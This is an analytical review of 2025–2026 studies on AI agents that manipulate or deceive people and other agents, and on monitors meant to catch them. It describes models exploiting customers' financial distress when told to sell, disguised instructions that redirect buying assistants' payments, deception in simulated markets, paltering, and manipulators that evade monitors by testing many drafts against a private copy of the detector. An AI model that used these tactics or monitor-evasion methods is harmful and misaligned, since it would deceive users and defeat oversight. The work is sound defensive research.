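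The developers' best answer is that, by default, AdNauseam neither hides nor clicks on advertisements on websites that commit to respecting "Do Not Track" requests in a form that software can check. The tennis shop could avoid the decoys by advertising on those sites, and a website could avoid them by changing its conduct. Deception that can be avoided in this way gives the other side a reason to stop, unlike indiscriminate deception. The threat of punishment can sustain restraint in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a similar way.

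### Wasting telephone scammers' time

Deceiving telephone scammers is easier to justify than deceiving advertisers, because scammers have no legitimate business to damage. In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI system that uses the voice of an elderly woman to keep scammers talking. O2 reported that Daisy had kept some of them on the line for 40 minutes.

Long calls are only an indirect measure of success. Suppose a scam centre has 100 workers who each spend seven hours a day on the phone, and decoys keep them on 100 calls a day of 40 minutes each. The centre loses about 67 of its 700 hours, so if it finds victims at a steady hourly rate, it will find nearly 10% fewer of them. It could recover the loss by hiring more people or by hanging up sooner.

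If scammers hang up sooner, that could help real targets. Scammers who learn to drop anyone who sounds like a confused elderly woman will also drop some real ones. The decoy then protects people even after scammers have adapted to it, as long as they can't tell it from a real person. This advantage would disappear if scammers handed their calls to AI systems, which cost very little to run. O2's figure isn't enough to tell which of these things happened, or whether anyone kept their savings because of Daisy.

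### Markets where AI agents deal with each other

Simulated markets come closest to the fund case, in which each side has an AI system. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, had AI assistants order meals or hire contractors for customers by talking to the AI agents of competing businesses. They tested six kinds of business description. One was honest, and the other five each used a different manipulation: fake awards, invented popularity, false alarms about rivals (such as food poisoning), or either a basic or a strong version of text disguised as instructions to the customer's assistant.

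Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, though the strong disguised instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Disguised instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business, and fake credentials and popularity also worked on the two small models.

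In these tests sellers deceived buyers' assistants, and deception worked best on weak systems. The results suggest the same would be true if assistants deceived sellers. A large broker can afford a strong model, while a small honest firm may run a cheap one, so an assistant that lies to sellers could end up fooling mainly those that pose the least threat to its user. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

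A seller could also exploit the assistants without lying. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could lead businesses to compete on response speed instead of price or quality. Because no participant in their markets learned from earlier rounds, they did not observe this shift, and their experiment cannot show whether deception escalates.

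*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a longer simulation in which 100 AI agents traded second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. A model under test then controlled 20 of the agents for another week. In one condition, it had ordinary instructions, which included listing only goods it owned and describing them truthfully. In another, it was also told to take money from other traders, for example by selling goods it did not have. The table gives the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed.

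| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Instructions to exploit others raised agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of goods the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results on the assumption that buyers who inspected an item would notice a problem and refuse to pay. Under that assumption, agents earned $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with instructions to exploit, so nearly all the gain from deception depended on buyers who confirmed deals they should have refused.

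In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that changes sellers' incentives. Sellers and buyers were all GPT-4o agents, and prices were fixed. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off. In some markets, only ratings discouraged lying. In others, a seller could back its claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, called a warrant, which it lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A challenge cost the buyer $1.

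If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, lying under a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars. Honest selling earns $4, so lying pays less once *p* exceeds one quarter, and buyers need not check every claim. In the simulation, warrants cut average counterfeit sales per run from 45.8 to 14.0, while sellers' profits rose by 32% and buyers' gains by 91%. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with human buyers also found less cheating under warrants. Warrants worked less well when sellers were told in messages that they were in a price war. Counterfeit sales then averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, a small difference given how much individual runs varied.

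Neither simulation tested counter-deception. The other 80 agents in Wang and colleagues' simulation kept their ordinary instructions throughout, and the buyers in Lei and colleagues' simulation could respond with ratings and challenges but had no goods of their own to misdescribe. Both studies show that checking can make deception much less profitable without anyone deceiving in return.

### Mistaken targets and honest counterparties

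An assistant that deceives only manipulators first has to recognise them, and false statements are poor evidence of manipulation. In Wang and colleagues' market, agents with honest instructions still sold unavailable or overstated goods in 15.4% of deals, often because they had promised one item to several buyers. Deadlines raised attempts at such double promises from 71 to 107 across all the runs, without any instruction to cheat.

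Suppose one seller in ten has instructions to exploit others and both groups behave as in the table. Of every 1,000 deals, about 172 would be bad, 33 from exploiters and 139 from sellers with honest instructions. An assistant that retaliates after every bad deal would target a seller with honest instructions about four times in five.

An assistant could greatly reduce mistakes by waiting for stronger evidence before deceiving the other system, or by using traps that honest parties rarely fall into, such as a decoy phone number that belongs to nobody. But in the fund case, an assistant with strong evidence of manipulation could show it to the user, who could then leave. Deception would help further only if she wanted to keep dealing with the broker or if other people needed protection.

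Deceiving the right target can still hurt honest bystanders, like the tennis shop whose advertising budget pays for a protest against tracking. The defender can reply that manipulators also hurt honest firms by taking their customers, so weakening manipulators may leave honest firms better off overall. This could be true, but it depends on how much each honest firm loses, which the assistant would have to estimate for firms it has never dealt with. Exemptions like AdNauseam's are more practical because they spare firms whose conduct software can check. Published rules on whom an assistant may deceive address the same problem.

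### Statements that nobody can rely on

Deception also makes true statements less useful. Suppose 30 of a broker's 100 clients have a cheaper offer from a rival. If only their assistants say so, the broker's AI can believe the claim and offer a discount. If half of the other 70 assistants make the same claim, it is true in only 30 cases out of 65, or 46%. A broker that gives the discount only when the claim is probably true will then stop giving it to anyone, including the 30 clients whose assistants told the truth.

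AI agents should never have relied on bare statements. A rival's signed quotation would prove that the offer exists, and a deposit could back claims that are harder to check. Lei and colleagues' results support requiring this kind of evidence. An assistant would therefore gain from bluffing only until sellers start to ask for proof. In the meantime, clients whose true claims are hard to document would suffer most.

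Deceiving machines could also backfire on the user's assistant, since it is also a machine that brokers want to influence. If the assistant treats invented offers and disguised instructions as normal tactics, it has little reason to expect brokers' systems to avoid them. If those systems deceive the assistant, it could pass the deception on to the user, who trusts its advice.

### Whether the habit carries over to the user

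The last drawback is that an assistant trained to deceive sellers may also become more willing to deceive its user. Training that rewards successful bluffs rewards the assistant for saying false things convincingly, and what it learns may not apply only to brokers, especially when the user is in the same conversation and reads every message. She will know the assistant is lying if it tells the broker's AI that she has another £50,000 to invest, but she may believe a false claim that a rival charges 0.1%.

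None of the market simulations tested whether deception spreads in this way, but Wang and colleagues found that instructions can affect a model's reasoning as well as its final action. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.4 considered overstating an item's condition 72 times under ordinary instructions and 1,025 times when instructed to exploit others. GPT-5.5's count barely changed, from 9 to 8, so the risk may differ greatly between models.

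The defender can point out that people often deceive opponents while staying honest with friends, as poker players do. Software can also show its user when it is deceiving someone else. AdNauseam, for example, lets its users watch it click on advertisements and look through the ones it has collected. An assistant could log each false statement it plans to make to a seller and ask the user to approve it first. This would protect the user's beliefs as long as the log is accurate, but it might not be if learning to deceive sellers also makes the assistant more likely to deceive its user. Researchers could test for this by training two copies of an assistant, one to bluff sellers and one to bargain truthfully, and comparing how often each misleads its own user about things the user cannot easily check.

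## Detecting manipulation and warning the user openly

An assistant can protect its user by telling her what the broker's AI is doing, without manipulating her or deceiving that system. In the fund case, it could point out that the fund's documents mention no deadline. This works only if the assistant recognises the manipulation and the warning improves the user's decisions. Several experiments from 2026 tested one or both of these conditions, though mostly against manipulators that had no indication they were being monitored.

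### Recognising manipulation and producing it

Paul Christiano's 2021 reply to Wei Dai assumed that the defender is as capable as the attacker and can therefore foresee any error the attacker foresees. On this argument, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing it. If the broker's AI can work out that a deadline will stop the user asking about fees, so can her assistant.

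Christiano also sketched a more formal version. Let *X* be the judgement the user would reach after ideal reflection, and *X*′ the judgement she reports after reading a message. Her assistant uses *X*′ as evidence to form its own best guess about *X*. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot expect the message to push that guess in any particular direction. Suppose both know that a false deadline raises users' ratings of the expensive fund by 20 points on average. If the user now rates the fund at 70, her assistant infers that she would have rated it at about 50 without the deadline. The false deadline makes her rating less informative without biasing the assistant's estimate.

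The argument assumes equal skill, so it doesn't apply to a user whose assistant is weaker than the broker's AI. It also covers only whether the assistant can recognize manipulation, and a user can ignore a correct warning. Christiano acknowledged another disadvantage for the defender, who has to guard against every message while the attacker can choose where to attack. He thought defenders had advantages too, for instance that attackers usually can't force anyone to read what they send.

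An assistant as skilled as a manipulative AI may also miss its tactics because it has less information. A broker's AI may have learned from 100,000 earlier chats that clients who talk about their children before hearing the fee are more likely to buy. Without data from those chats, an equally skilled assistant would treat a question about the user's children as small talk.

The attacker also knows which remarks it decided not to send. Suppose each remark in an honest conversation changes the user's rating by a random amount, normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. An attacker who drafts five such remarks and always sends the one that most favours the expensive fund moves her rating towards it by about 1.16 points each time, on average. After four remarks, the total is about 4.7 points, a shift that an honest conversation would produce only 1% of the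 time. After nine remarks, the chance of an honest conversation moving her as far as the attacker does is about 1 in 4,000. The assistant can therefore notice the pattern, as Christiano expected, even if every remark looks natural. But honest remarks would also push her steadily towards the expensive fund if it really were better, so an assistant that doesn't know which fund is better cannot use the direction of the remarks to tell manipulation from honest advice.

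The assistant can at least look up a fund's fees. Even a cleverer assistant might not help with the moral questions that worried Dai, because we lack a standard for judging the argument.

Everyday choices can raise a milder form of this problem. For example, how much risk a user should take with £10,000 depends partly on what they care about, so an assistant may wrongly treat a fair argument for taking risks as manipulation.

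### A monitor weaker than the manipulator

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads a person's conversation with an AI and sends them private notes when it suspects manipulation. The warden cannot block or rewrite anything. Each of 120 participants made four decisions after talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, which folders to open to a coding agent, which strategy to pitch to a board and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee and was not the best choice for the participant. In the other two, it helped honestly. Some participants had a warden throughout and the others had none.

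The manipulator succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the manipulator's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in file access and 38 in the board pitch. The 19-point reduction in hiring was not statistically significant. The investment task closely resembles the fund case, so the study is some of the best evidence that open warnings can protect a user from a broker's AI. The warden was also the weaker system, since it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the manipulator on the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

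Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the people with language models from seven families and ran 14 scenarios. The most capable model in each family played the manipulator, and the least capable played its target. The table shows the manipulator's success rate with monitors of different strengths.

| Monitor | Manipulator succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (as capable as the target) | 13.5% |
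| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (as capable as the manipulator) | 10.8% |

The weak monitor provided nearly nine-tenths as much protection as the strong monitor, which is the one the parity argument predicts should cope. The strong monitor did significantly better, but only by 2.7 points. Recognising manipulation therefore seems to take less skill than producing it, at least with these manipulators.

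But a monitor can also reduce manipulation without recognising it, by making its user suspicious of everyone. In the simulation, monitors reduced the success of honest agents by 14.8 points, so part of the protection probably came from general caution. Telling the targets to be sceptical worked about as well as having a monitor, although several monitors did better. The monitors did distinguish somewhat between manipulators and honest agents, sending more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulators. Manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the monitor could explain its warnings than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk.

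The manipulators also had little reason to be subtle, because their instructions were to persuade the target and did not mention a monitor. Christiano's argument is about attackers who search for whatever message will work, and an attacker who had to get past a monitor would search differently. The simulation therefore shows that weak monitors can catch careless manipulators, but not how well they would do against careful ones.

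### Detecting manipulation from the text alone

Other tests suggest that recognition is harder than the warden results imply. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied company chatbots that exploit what customers tell them about themselves. They recorded which of two options a model recommended without a goal, then gave it the goal of selling the other one. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

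Across 540 such scenarios, 14 of 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a detector that sees only the conversation can tell exploitation from ordinary sales talk. General-purpose language models did badly when the researchers simply asked them. Gemini 3.6 Flash judged replies by Gemini models correctly only 57.6% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. This counts against the parity argument, since the model was one of the three that wrote those replies. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples averaged 83% accuracy. A monitor's training on the specific task may therefore matter more than its general ability.

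Some of the failures may also have occurred because the detectors had no information about which option the company was promoting. The researchers labelled the data using two other language models that had this information, and these labels closely matched human judgement. This fits Christiano's condition that the defender must know what the attacker knows, although the labelling models may also have done better because they went through each reply sentence by sentence. An assistant in the fund case should therefore find out which fund pays the broker more before it interprets the conversation.

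Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran into the same difficulty when they designed a chat interface that names the manipulative tactic in each reply. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other. A language model's labels matched theirs barely more than expected by chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Smith and colleagues therefore took the labels from the manipulative chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden incentive to use, and the interface showed this plan to the user.

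In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the manipulator's goal than those who didn't see them. This suggests how much warnings could achieve if detection were nearly perfect, but a real assistant has no access to the broker's plans. The study also had no honest agent, so it cannot show whether the interface made people reject good advice.

### Better decisions without greater awareness

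*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a dark pattern, a tactic that exploits people's mental shortcuts to steer them. It might flatter the participant, claim to remember the smell of bread, or praise one hotel at length and describe a cheaper, better-rated rival in one plain sentence. In some groups, a separate model read each turn, and when it detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog barked, named the tactic and invited the participant to think again.

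Participants with no help followed the chatbot's steer 71.7% of the time, and 50% of them picked the worse hotel. Those who got warnings they could dismiss followed it 53.7% of the time, and 13% picked the worse hotel. A third group, who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, followed the steer 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the first two groups. People briefed on the tactics beforehand followed it about 60% of the time, a reduction that was not quite significant.

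The warnings did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Those with dismissible warnings flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% for those with no help, and they reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. With only 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small improvement. People may also notice something odd without saying so. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some users did not challenge a chatbot's strange behaviour because they doubted their own judgement or assumed the AI was right.

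This is a mixed result for epistemic autonomy, which includes being able to see what influences one's choices. The warnings may have prompted people to compare the hotels' prices and ratings, in which case they reasoned well without thinking of the chatbot as manipulative. Or people may have avoided whatever the dog barked at. The results fit both explanations. The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so some participants may just have become less willing to accept any suggestions.

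More detailed disclosures may help people understand how they are being manipulated. Smith and colleagues tested an interface that highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how it might work on the reader and named the incentive behind it. Participants who saw these disclosures rated the advice as more biased and the agent as less ethical. In interviews about an early version, one user said they had felt pushed without knowing how until the labels made it clearer. The ratings are weak evidence that participants understood the manipulation, because they may have been repeating what the interface had told them.

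In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how 303 people responded to deception by compromised AI agents, and concluded that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and are easy to verify. In the fund case, a link to the page that lists the yearly fee would let her check the warning in seconds. A general warning that the broker is putting pressure on her would give her nothing to check, so she could only trust the assistant or ignore the warning.

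### The monitor as a second persuader

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise that their result is also troubling, because a monitor that reframes another system's messages while the user reads them adds a second layer of persuasion. If the monitor can change people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, a company with other aims could use the same mechanism to steer them.

For example, an assistant's provider might earn referral fees from one broker. The assistant could warn about every pushy reply from competing brokers' AIs and say nothing when the favoured broker's AI is just as pushy. Each warning would be true, but together they would mislead the user, which is a form of paltering. An auditor could test for this by giving the assistant equally manipulative replies from different brokers and comparing how often it warns about each.

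Unlike a false deadline, which works only if the user doesn't check it, a warning is visible, has a known source and can often be checked. How close it comes to rational persuasion depends partly on its content. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' dog named a suspected tactic and asked a question. In one note, Wachowiak and colleagues' warden told a user that the broker was playing down expected returns, then advised the user to stick to their own calculations, which amounted to recommending a fund. This may be good advice, but the user is then relying on the warden's judgment about funds as well as its ability to spot manipulation.

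Monitoring also raises privacy concerns because the monitor has to read the whole conversation. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to follow the chatbot more and to report less awareness of manipulation. The correlations were modest (0.22 and −0.33), and the researchers measured trust only after the task. Still, a monitor that collected such data could be used to identify the users who are easiest to steer. The researchers therefore want monitors to run on the user's own device and to undergo independent audits, although their own prototype ran on their server.

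### The price of false alarms

In Wachowiak and colleagues' human study, the warden also reduced the share of good outcomes with honest agents by 8.6 points. In hiring, it too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice to aim for the highest expected return as manipulative. It also reinforced some users' existing preference for avoiding the worst outcome. As in Dai's moral cases, part of the disagreement was about what to value, which a detector can't settle by looking for manipulation.

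Whether a monitor is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are manipulative. In every 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35.0*p* bad outcomes and causes 8.6(1 − *p*). If both kinds of error are equally bad, it pays only when *p* is greater than

8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%.

The simulated results, with 22.3 points gained against manipulators and 14.8 lost with honest agents, put the threshold at about 40%.

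The two errors will rarely be equally harmful. If falling for manipulation does *w* times as much harm as losing a good outcome to a false alarm, the threshold in the human study becomes 8.6/(8.6 + 35.0*w*).

| Harm from manipulation compared with harm from a false alarm | Threshold, human study | Threshold, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% | 57% |
| Equal | 20% | 40% |
| 4 times as much | 6% | 14% |
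| 10 times as much | 2% | 6% |

In the fund case, buying the expensive fund costs the user about £6,800 over twenty years. If a false alarm instead scares her into swapping an honestly recommended 0.2% fund for one that charges 0.4%, it costs her about £1,100. Manipulation is then about six times as harmful as a false alarm, and the warden does more good than harm if more than about 4% of conversations are manipulative.

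The 8.6-point figure is rough. With a warden, participants often offered the honest coding agent narrower access instead of refusing, which may have been sensible. In the board pitch, they chose the better strategy more often. But the calculation leaves out the user's time, any lasting distrust of honest firms and people's tendency to ignore repeated warnings.

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and it depends on what counts as manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a benchmark that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. That rate is well above all but the highest threshold in the table, but the benchmark counts flattery as a dark pattern. Attempts to steer someone into a bad investment are probably much rarer.

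When manipulation is rare, most warnings are false, even from a fairly accurate monitor. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, 10 of the 28 turns were scripted to be manipulative. A monitor that showed dismissible warnings caught about 87% of the scripted tactics and raised about four alarms in the other 18 turns. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of those other turns, so nearly all of these four alarms were false. About two-thirds of all the warnings were still right, because manipulation was so common in the study. If only one turn in 20 had been manipulative, about one warning in six would have been right.

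False alarms also affect how much manipulation persists once both sides adapt. Suppose clients switch on a monitor only when more than 20% of conversations are manipulative. Suppose also that honest selling persuades 45% of clients to buy the expensive fund, while manipulation persuades 65.4% of clients without a monitor and 30.4% of those with one. Brokers then sell more by manipulating as long as fewer than about 58% of clients use monitors. If all clients used monitors, no broker would manipulate, so clients would switch their monitors off to avoid the false alarms. Once no client used a monitor, every broker would manipulate.

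The only equilibrium lies in between, with about 58% of users monitored and about 20% of conversations manipulative. If better detectors cut the harm of false alarms from 8.6 points to 2, the equilibrium share of manipulative conversations would fall to about 5%. An assistant that monitored every conversation regardless would remove the brokers' incentive to manipulate, but its users would have to tolerate the false alarms.

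### Manipulators that try to avoid detection

The manipulator could not adapt to the monitor in the studies by Wachowiak and colleagues and Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Wachowiak and colleagues' manipulator could react to what the user wrote but had no access to the monitor's notes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues fixed the type and timing of each tactic in advance. Smith and colleagues told their agent to back off rather than escalate when a participant resisted.

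Jiang and colleagues instructed models to hide the company's goal and write like neutral advisers. Among the nine open models they tested, this reduced the share of replies that pushed the goal from 54.1% to 26.2%, which is encouraging. But a customer's money worries still raised the rate of exploitation by about 10 points, as they had when the models were not told to hide the goal.

The researchers scored detectors by how often they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained only on undisguised pushes still scored about 89% to 90% at telling exploitative pushes from other pushes. But their score for detecting whether a company's instructions lay behind a push fell from about 94% to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones. In the fund case, the assistant could still warn the user that the broker's AI was exploiting her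 money worries, but it would have much more trouble showing a regulator that the broker had told its AI to do so.

The models in this experiment were told to hide but were not told what the detectors had caught. A real broker could obtain the same assistant its clients use and test drafts on it privately. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed between 15% and 29% of open models' exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability. If a monitor misses each draft with an independent probability of 15%, at least one of 12 drafts will get through 86% of the time. The persuasion system that Hackenburg and colleagues built already wrote at least 12 drafts per turn. Drafts by one model tend to resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower unless the broker varied them deliberately.

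This gives the broker an advantage even when both sides are equally skilled, because the assistant usually can't practise on a private copy of the broker's AI. The assistant's developer can respond by updating the monitor often or keeping part of it secret, although secrecy makes the monitor harder for users and auditors to inspect. There seems to be no published experiment in which a manipulator learns from a live monitor over repeated rounds, so it is hard to say whether open warnings would lead brokers to manipulate less or to manipulate in ways that monitors miss.

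### Building manipulators to train defences

One proposal from AI alignment research is to prepare for manipulative AI systems by building one first. A laboratory would train an advanced model to persuade human volunteers of both true and false claims. A second model would study the cases in which volunteers came to believe falsehoods and describe the techniques clearly enough for a person to recognise them. The laboratory would then train detectors to spot these techniques, and people could check samples of the detectors' work. Next, it would train the persuader against volunteers who had the detectors' help, so that the persuader had to find new techniques for the detectors to learn. The laboratory would release only the detectors. Repeating this for each generation of models might keep the detectors somewhat ahead of the systems that people encounter.

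The process might also favour honest argument. When defending a true claim, the persuader could use methods that work better for truths than for falsehoods, such as citing evidence that is easy to check. The detectors would learn to treat those methods as a good sign, and they would be much harder to use when defending a falsehood.

In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) built a system with a similar division of labour. One agent writes content using chosen persuasion tactics, and another tries to identify the tactics. A third produces material to prepare readers for them, and a fourth estimates whether the preparation worked. Detection performance varied considerably with the language model the agents used.

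The main risk of the proposal is that the persuader might discover techniques that influence almost anyone, which criminals, advertisers and political operatives would want too. They could use the techniques before most people had the detectors, and learning to resist a technique may not be easier than learning to use it. One critic compared the idea to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The persuader might also manipulate the people who test it. A laboratory could reduce that risk by letting only a few people, with no access to its other systems, talk to the persuader.

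Using weaker language models as targets instead of human volunteers would be safer, but the persuader might then learn tricks that fool only models. Wachowiak and colleagues found that, in most of the tasks they compared, simulated targets followed the warden's advice about manipulators much more closely than people did. A defence that looks strong in simulation could therefore fail with real users.

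Some of the benefit may be available without an unusually persuasive model. Jiang and colleagues retrained their detectors on replies that ordinary open models had written under several kinds of instruction, including one to hide the goal. The detectors' score for recognising a company's instructions behind disguised persuasion by closed models rose from 53% to 84%. Detectors trained without one style of hiding scored 14 to 20 points lower on that style than detectors trained on it. Stronger manipulators would therefore be worth their risks mainly if they revealed effective techniques that ordinary models do not produce when told to hide a goal.

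## Whether truthful counter-argument can match manipulation

A user's assistant can warn her that the broker's AI is rushing her, but the warning won't help her judge whether the expensive fund is worth its fee, so the assistant also has to argue about the fund itself. An assistant limited to open defence cannot invent evidence, secretly play on her fears or hide its aims, while the broker's AI can do all three. In the contest model, when the assistant counted the harm to its user, counter-manipulation improved her odds only if it was more than twice as persuasive as open defence for the same effort. Experiments from 2026 give a rough idea of the real ratio, at least for lying.

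### How much lying adds

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. Participants chatted with the AI for several minutes and then rated the theory again.

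The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In two, the model had permission to invent evidence, and in the third it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | False claims | Arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
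| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to lie | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.55 | 5.9% | −10.98 | 4.0% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false. When GPT-4o could lie, it moved people towards the theories about as far as it moved them away, so being right gave it no advantage on average. Being right may have helped it cause large changes in belief, though. With safeguards removed, the model moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory and 7% when it argued for one.

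An honest assistant in the fund case is in much the same position as the model that argued against the theories. Telling that model to be truthful reduced its effect from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that could be due to chance. On these figures, freedom to lie made it about 1.2 times as persuasive, well short of twice. The truthful model's effect was also close to the 11.9 to 13.6 points that the lying models achieved when they argued for the theories.

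This comparison is weak evidence of what a determined liar could add, because standard GPT-4o was allowed to lie but rarely did when the facts supported its argument. The version without safeguards made over twice as many false claims when arguing against theories and did no better. But neither version was told to frighten people or exploit their weaknesses, so the ratio of 1.2 applies only to lying, not to manipulation in general.

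The truthfulness experiment was also separate from the others and not preregistered. Its participants were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. The age difference might explain part of the fall from 11.9 points to 4.55, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since arguments against the theories worked about as well on the younger group.

People do not seem to prefer honest advisers unless they can see whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic or probability with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. If participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the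 unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Being right helped an adviser only when the participant was already very confident.

A user who picks a fund may not know for years whether she chose well. Her assistant can give her quicker feedback by starting with claims she can check immediately, such as the fee. Otherwise, she may trust it no more than she trusts the broker's AI, even though it is honest.

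### Models that refuse to argue for falsehoods

The instruction to be truthful worked partly by making GPT-4o change sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to. It often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Since the average over all conversations was a rise of 4.55 points, the remaining ones must have raised belief by about

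(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.8 points.

Promoting theories had about 7.3 points less effect with the truthful model than with the standard model that was free to lie. Roughly 4 of these points came from weaker persuasion when the truthful model followed instructions, and 3 from its failures to follow them. By this calculation, the failures account for a little under half of the fall, though the paper attributes it largely to them. The split is approximate because the model probably declined to promote the theories that were hardest to defend.

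In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly will not promote falsehoods. This protects the user only if the broker uses such a model, and a broker who wants to deceive can choose another. A sales pitch also looks more innocent than a conspiracy theory, and nearly all the models Jiang and colleagues tested pushed the company's option.

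Claude was the most persuasive of the three models that complied, and false claims made up a smaller share of its case for the theories (40.7%) than of Grok's (82.1%) or Gemini's (88.6%). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier finding that conversations containing more falsehoods were no more persuasive.

### Misleading people with true statements

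GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when it had to be truthful. Few of its claims were false, and false claims do not seem to have been necessary to raise belief. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments that allowed lying and by 5.1 points in the one that did not.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place true claims side by side to imply something false. An instruction to be accurate may not prevent this, because it applies to each claim separately and the model might never state the false conclusion.

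For example, suppose the expensive fund beat the cheaper one in three of the last four years but lost so much in the other year that its investors ended up behind. A fact-checker would pass the true statement "It won in three of the last four years," but the user would still conclude that the expensive fund had done better overall. To prevent this, a truth constraint would have to cover the overall impression as well as the individual statements, and somebody would have to judge what impression a reasonable listener would form.

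If a broker's AI misleads a user with true but selective statements, her assistant needs to know which fact is missing. Here it could add the four-year total, which is easier than proving that the broker's AI was trying to mislead her.

### Correcting a deception afterwards

After each attempt by an AI to promote a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants in writing that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the experiment with safeguards removed, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below.

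The corrector did not have to be as capable as the deceiver. In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o made all the corrections and reversed the effect of deception by newer models. In the same experiment, participants whom an AI had talked out of a theory did not return to it after a corrective conversation, so the corrections did not simply make people doubt whatever they had last heard.

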